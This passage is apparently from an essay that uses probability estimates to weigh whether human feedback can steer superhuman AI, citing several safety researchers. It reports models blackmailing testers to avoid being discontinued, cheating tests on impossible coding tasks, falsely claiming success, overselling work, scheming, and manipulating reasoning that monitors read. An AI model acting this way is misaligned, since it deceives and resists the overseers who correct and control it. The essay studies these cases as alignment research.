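Successful fixes are easier to find. Jan Leike describes one in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Many models of early 2025 would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic wrote example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and reward-model data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate was essentially zero. Similarly, jasmi.news argues that OpenAI was able to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, and eventually did, and that the trouble lay in the company's competing aims. These successes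 lower the forecaster's estimate only to 42%, because a company that will one day lose control of a superhuman model could also have fixed visible faults in a weaker one.

If the forecaster has seen one weakly opposed flaw survive and one targeted fix succeed, and treats the two observations as independent, her estimate ends at 52.5%, almost where it began.

The origin of a flaw affects the forecast only by changing the likelihoods. If the flaw was well established before preference training, weak feedback was more likely to leave it in place even with capable raters. Raising the chance that it survives capable raters from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the probability that raters cannot steer the model from 60% to 53%. If the ratings had created the flaw, raters would have preferred a falsehood they could have recognised. A forecaster who thinks this is twice as likely when raters cannot steer the model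 would move from 50% to 67%. An early origin therefore makes a surviving flaw weaker evidence against raters, unless they had tried hard to remove it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

After the first report of a weakly opposed flaw, later reports rarely justify a full update, because many of the models come from similar pipelines. Developers start from the same few base models, have leading assistants write their example answers, and use language models to grade the results. Once one such model has shown the flaw, the next is likely to show it whether or not raters can steer superhuman systems. Suppose each later report has a 98% chance of appearing if raters cannot steer them and a 95% chance if they can. Then the first report takes a forecaster from 50% to 60%, and the next four together take her only to 63%. Five full updates would have taken her to 88%.

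Reports of success have the same problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses the plan to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next generation of models is safe. It describes ten hypothetical research papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. All ten may rely on one assumption, for example that the model behaves like a character learned in pretraining.

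Some invented numbers show how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose each paper always comes out reassuring if the model is safe, and does so half the time if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers would lower a 50% probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption shared by all ten papers is false, and that if it is, they would all be reassuring even if the model were scheming. The probability of scheming then falls only to about 9%, although nobody made a mistake in any single paper.

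Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of links between pieces of evidence: the agents' shared weights and training data, the reviewers' shared biases, and the researchers' shared methods. Some links are hard to spot because a group of papers can be dependent as a whole even when any two of them are independent. For sycophancy, tests of models from before ChatGPT therefore add more evidence than a test of another recent assistant.

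### Who supervises, and whether anyone can check

A single number for "raters can steer" leaves out differences between kinds of work. Here, a task is checkable if a person or a program can establish the right answer without using more time or money than the developer will accept during training.

Comparing two assistants that flatter users equally often isolates the effect of origin if one did so before preference training and the other learned to during it. The early origin is encouraging because the raters did not cause the flaw, but it leaves the developer with no earlier, cleaner version of the model to go back to. The table gives a judgement on whether a pretraining origin makes the flaw harder to remove from a stronger system.

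| Source of supervision | Checkable task | Task nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preferences | Lowers the difficulty: raters did not cause the flaw and can mark it down | Raises it: ratings no longer separate the answers, so the inherited habit stays |
| Checked outcomes | Unchanged: a check that penalises the flaw works whatever its origin | Raises it: no check applies, and dropping the ratings does not remove the habit |
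| Raters helped by AI | Unchanged: developers can test the helper on known answers | Raises it, probably the most: the helper may have inherited the same flaw |

The formula for preference training implies that sycophancy falls less as raters get worse at picking the truthful answer. If a model agrees with mistaken users 90% of the time before training and β is 0.25, training cuts agreement to 14% when raters pick the truthful answer in 73% of comparisons, but only to 64% when they pick it in 60%. At 50%, raters can no longer tell the answers apart, and agreement stays at 90% however strong the optimisation. The model's behaviour then depends on what it learned in pretraining, unless the reward model has picked up an accidental preference.

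Good habits from pretraining would last in the same way, which is one reason for optimism. If raters eventually cannot tell good answers from bad ones, a model that begins honest should stay fairly honest. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, told Transformer that pretraining on human data gives a model that "understands human values fairly innately".

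A stronger model may not inherit the same habits as a weaker one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that a model can imitate many characters, including its own guess at how a superintelligent system would behave. A weak model imitates such a system badly, so reinforcement learning favours other characters, such as the AIs of fiction. A more capable model could imitate it well, and training might then select that character, whether its aims were good or bad. If he is right, a careful survey of today's base models would not show which habits a much stronger model will have when reinforcement learning begins.

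Raters who can't identify the right answer may still be able to reject a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes using this partial knowledge on problems that cross several fields. A cardiologist might rule out one of four diagnoses without knowing which of the other three is correct. If she is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong diagnoses, a model that is right 70% of the time will choose the excluded one on about 10% of questions, because a third of its wrong answers will match her exclusion. A developer can therefore estimate the model's accuracy from how often it chooses excluded answers. This makes it possible to check some tasks that seemed uncheckable, but only when the answer comes from a list and each expert is right about what she excludes.

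When a check penalises the flaw, its origin hardly matters. Training on unanswerable problems taught models to stop guessing, and it would presumably do so wherever the guessing came from. On tasks without a check, an early origin raises the difficulty for systems built the way today's are, contrary to the inheritance reading. Replacing raters with automatic checks would remove a flaw that the ratings had created, but not one that was already there. The OLMo 3 models trained from the base on mathematics and code kept most of their base model's pattern of yielding. An early origin lowers the difficulty only for a system that also skips pretraining on human text.

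The alternative is to hope that good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will happen automatically. Models already write well though no program can score an essay, which some people offer as a counterexample, but Bowkis and colleagues attribute this success to ordinary feedback, since people judge writing reliably.

They also consider training on a related task that is easier to score. A developer who wants an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the wrong thing. The developer also can't check whether the skill carried over to designing experiments, because she can't score that task.

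Proposals to give human raters help from AI move the hard part of the judgement elsewhere. In debate, the hard part is judging the arguments. Recursive reward modelling gives parts of the judgement to trained evaluators, each supervised by another, with human judgement at the top. Process reward models score each step of the work instead of the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, that the evidence for process reward models comes mostly from mathematics and code, and that it is too early to rank the methods for agents in commercial use.

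A pretraining origin matters when an AI helper assists a human rater, because the helper probably learned from much the same text as the model it reviews. Suppose the rater and the helper each miss 40% of false answers. If their misses are unrelated, 16% get past both, but if the helper learned the same misconceptions the rater holds and misses the same answers, 40% get past, and the rater may be more confident than she would have been alone. On tasks with checkable answers, a developer can measure this overlap and choose a different helper.

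Breaking a hard question into easier ones helps only if people can judge the pieces. Bowkis and colleagues note that most such methods rely on a single person being able to give a clear and correct verdict on every piece. Experts will disagree about some pieces, and combining uncertain verdicts raises the same problem as combining ten papers that share an assumption. They suggest testing the methods with laypeople on work that only experts can judge, so that the results can be checked against the experts' answers. This would directly test whether help can make up for missing knowledge.

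### What developers and researchers expect

Most published forecasts about superhuman models are based on what happens when people can no longer tell what the right answer is, and few are based on sycophancy or fabrication.

Leike's essay is among the more optimistic from a developer. He reports large improvements during 2025 on an automated test in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. He also says Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, though it spent a good part of the year on them. His best guess is that the tasks for which the company had labels don't benefit from extra reasoning, so its methods had little to add. He expects people to need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and more trustworthy than they are, which could then work on the harder problem. He thinks people could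 still read and understand that model's work.

Hubinger supports the same plan but thinks researchers must work on the hard parts themselves. He expects developers to need a training procedure they can trust in advance, because they won't be able to tell afterwards whether it worked. He prefers evidence from tests on models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. He is positive about the behaviour of current models but remains very worried about future ones, so his worry can't be based on current flaws.

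OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that current techniques for alignment and monitoring may soon be inadequate, according to TechRadar's *We can’t control AI if we can’t control where it gets its information from*. His reason was that OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable as the reasoning grows more complex and models get better at manipulating it.

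Bowkis and colleagues cite current failures, such as convincing but false mathematical proofs and agents that oversell unfinished work. They report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They use these as examples of errors that people can mostly still catch. Their forecast depends instead on later training on human approval, which they expect to concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers miss.

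Christiano relies more on recent behaviour than anyone else here, but not on behaviour inherited from pretraining. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Because this argument is about the effects of rewards, it would be just as worrying if base models were perfectly honest. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

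The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) bases this forecast on the claims that such systems would pursue goals and that the goals would very likely be wrong. Flattery and invented facts are not among its key points. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the essay, debated Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current institutions, and *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Irving indicated high disagreement. So even a researcher who expects human feedback to fail on the hardest tasks can think that other methods might work.

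Some people draw strong, mostly hopeful conclusions from current models. *Alignment will happen by default* argues that models already try to do what people intend, and that this has held as companies applied more reinforcement learning. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the more cautious claim that following instructions will at least plausibly carry over to far more powerful systems with ordinary training.

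In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that current models were more aligned than he had expected. His odds fell by a factor of about 8 to 19. In the worked update, one successful fix on a checkable task reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.36, so a change that large would take seven to ten independent successes. Successes on similar models are unlikely to be that independent, though his estimate covers more than steering by ratings and he may have other reasons for the change.

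Others think current results are weak evidence either way. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that nobody should expect methods that work on weaker systems to carry over to superintelligence, because nobody can predict what it will be like. By the same reasoning, a failure on a weaker system is also limited evidence about superintelligence. Hubinger comes close to this view when he writes that the misaligned behaviour so far has been the easy kind, which people can verify directly.

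Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research account, calls present behaviour "some evidence" about how alignment will go, and thinks the relationship is complicated. He also treats it as evidence about the companies, especially how sloppy they will be when in a great hurry. That inference doesn't depend on where a flaw began. OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts would be just as strong evidence about the company if all of the flattery had come from internet text.
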